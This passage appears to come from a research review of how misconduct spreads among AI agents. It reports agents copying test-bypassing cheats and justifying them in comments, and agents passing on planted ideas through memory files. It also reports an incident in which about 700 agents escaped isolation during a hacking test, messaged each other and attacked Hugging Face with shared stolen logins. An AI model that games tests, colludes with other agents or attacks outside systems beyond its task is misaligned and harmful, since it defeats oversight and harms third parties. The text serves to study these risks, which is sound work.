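| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

As a control, Hu and colleagues used solutions from models that had gone through only part of the training. The cheating rate never exceeded 2.1% with these solutions, so nearly all of the cheating in the table is due to spread.

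In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied and the one Anthropic model didn't, whereas here Claude Opus 4.7 copied and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. The model versions, tasks and instructions differ. The coders in the second study had no explicit rule against bypassing the tests, so they could copy without breaking a rule. A model's tendency to copy in one set-up is a poor guide to whether it will copy in the other.

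The second trained cheater used a different trick and had much less influence. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 18.6% of cases when it could see ten of this cheater's solutions. Each result comes from 163 problems and three random seeds, so it is precise for that cheater, but two cheaters are too few to show how influential such agents usually are.

GPT-5.5 looks less resistant once it gets feedback. With the first trained cheater's solutions in view, it cheated in 14.5% to 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the error messages. Some of this could be a response to failure alone. In a related experiment, one agent planned and another wrote the code. When the planner was honest, as a control, cheating stayed at or below 1% even with feedback, but GPT-5.5 was not tested in that experiment.

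Hu and colleagues also tested for a cascade by sending solutions along chains of six ordinary agents. Only the first agent saw the trained cheater's work, and each later agent saw its predecessor's passing solutions. Across all problems, honest solutions gradually diluted the cheats. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains and increased in some Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

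Their *propagation factor* describes when cheating grows. Let x be the small share of cheats among the solutions available and k the number each agent sees. An agent sees a cheat with a probability of about k × x and then copies it with probability θ₁. Without a cheat in view, it solves the problem honestly with probability u₀. The share of cheats among its passing solutions is therefore about k × x × θ₁ / u₀, which is the old share multiplied by

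R = k × θ₁ / u₀

With five solutions in view and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 on problems that agents solve 80% of the time, so cheating dies out, and 1.7 on problems that they solve 30% of the time, so cheating grows. R describes the share of cheats among solutions, so the size of the group doesn't limit it as it limits conversions per defector. But the formula assumes that the chance of copying stays constant, and in the Gemini chains that chance may have risen as the justifications improved.

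Ideas can also spread among agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. They gave one agent in each team of six coding agents such an idea, for example a passion for protecting whales. They counted another agent as infected if a language model gave its memory file the top score for advocating the idea.

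The researchers also passed ideas along chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between sessions. An agent counted as infected if its files had content likely to make it pass something on, whether or not the original idea was intact. Separate questions measured how much of that idea remained. In some chains, infection stayed about as common from one step to the next while the idea faded. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the notion of a chain of minds. Whether an idea spread or died out in such a chain depends on the measure used.

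The three definitions lead to very different baselines:

| Experiment | What counts as transmission | Rate without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | The agent breaks the rule on the problem where it saw a cheat | 0–44% for GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Trained cheaters | The agent uses a known trick on a new problem | 0–2% |
| Ideas in coding teams | The agent's memory file advocates the idea | Presumably near zero |

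Coding agents rarely advocate for whales in their notes unprompted, so when such advocacy appears, it almost certainly came from the first agent. Cheating on a faulty test can't be traced this way, because any agent can think of it independently.

However, an agent's memory file doesn't show how it will act. Agents tried to contact a system outside their workspace in only one of 20 trials with an idea about AI supremacy, although they altered files inside the workspace more often. Also, much of the spread within teams came directly from the first agent. When that agent could message only one teammate, few of the others adopted the idea.

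Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the risk as "real but currently limited", partly because a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infection. They also note that they calculated the error bars for the chains taking the previous step's outcome as given. Whole chains would vary more, so measuring how reliably an idea survives ten steps requires repeating the chain from the beginning.

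### An attack without a control group

The largest known case of joint misconduct by AI agents occurred during a hacking test, not an experiment on spread. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a given flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

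How widely the attack appears to have spread depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined quickly. If the "tens of thousands" of agents launched numbered at least 20,000, fewer than 4% of them took part. The investigation covers only agents that used the board, so it can't show what the others did.

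The agents on the board had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they ran on a few models and had the same goal. Most also found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they were already more inclined to misconduct than the average agent. Without a comparison group that had the same tasks but no board, we can't tell how much of the 90% came from agents influencing each other and how much came from these shared causes.

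There is strong evidence that information passed between agents. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. It later found a way to make the company's servers reveal unrelated data, and hundreds of agents switched to this attack after another agent reproduced it and posted the result. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that handed out work to others. Of 30 agents they sampled, 9 had received assignments from it, either directly or through other agents. A count of how many agents joined doesn't distinguish those that followed an assignment from those that copied other agents.

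It is harder to tell whether the board also made agents more willing to attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group and wanted to help their peers. Some ran experiments that risked their own score to get information for the others, which would count as cooperation in a public goods game.

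Researchers could get a rough baseline by checking how often agents that never found the board tried to break into outside systems. This comparison would probably overstate the board's influence, because the agents that found it had been searching for ways to cheat. It would be better to run the same tasks in a sealed environment with several separate populations and randomly choose which ones get a message channel. Each population would then count as one observation, as the July incident does despite its 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.
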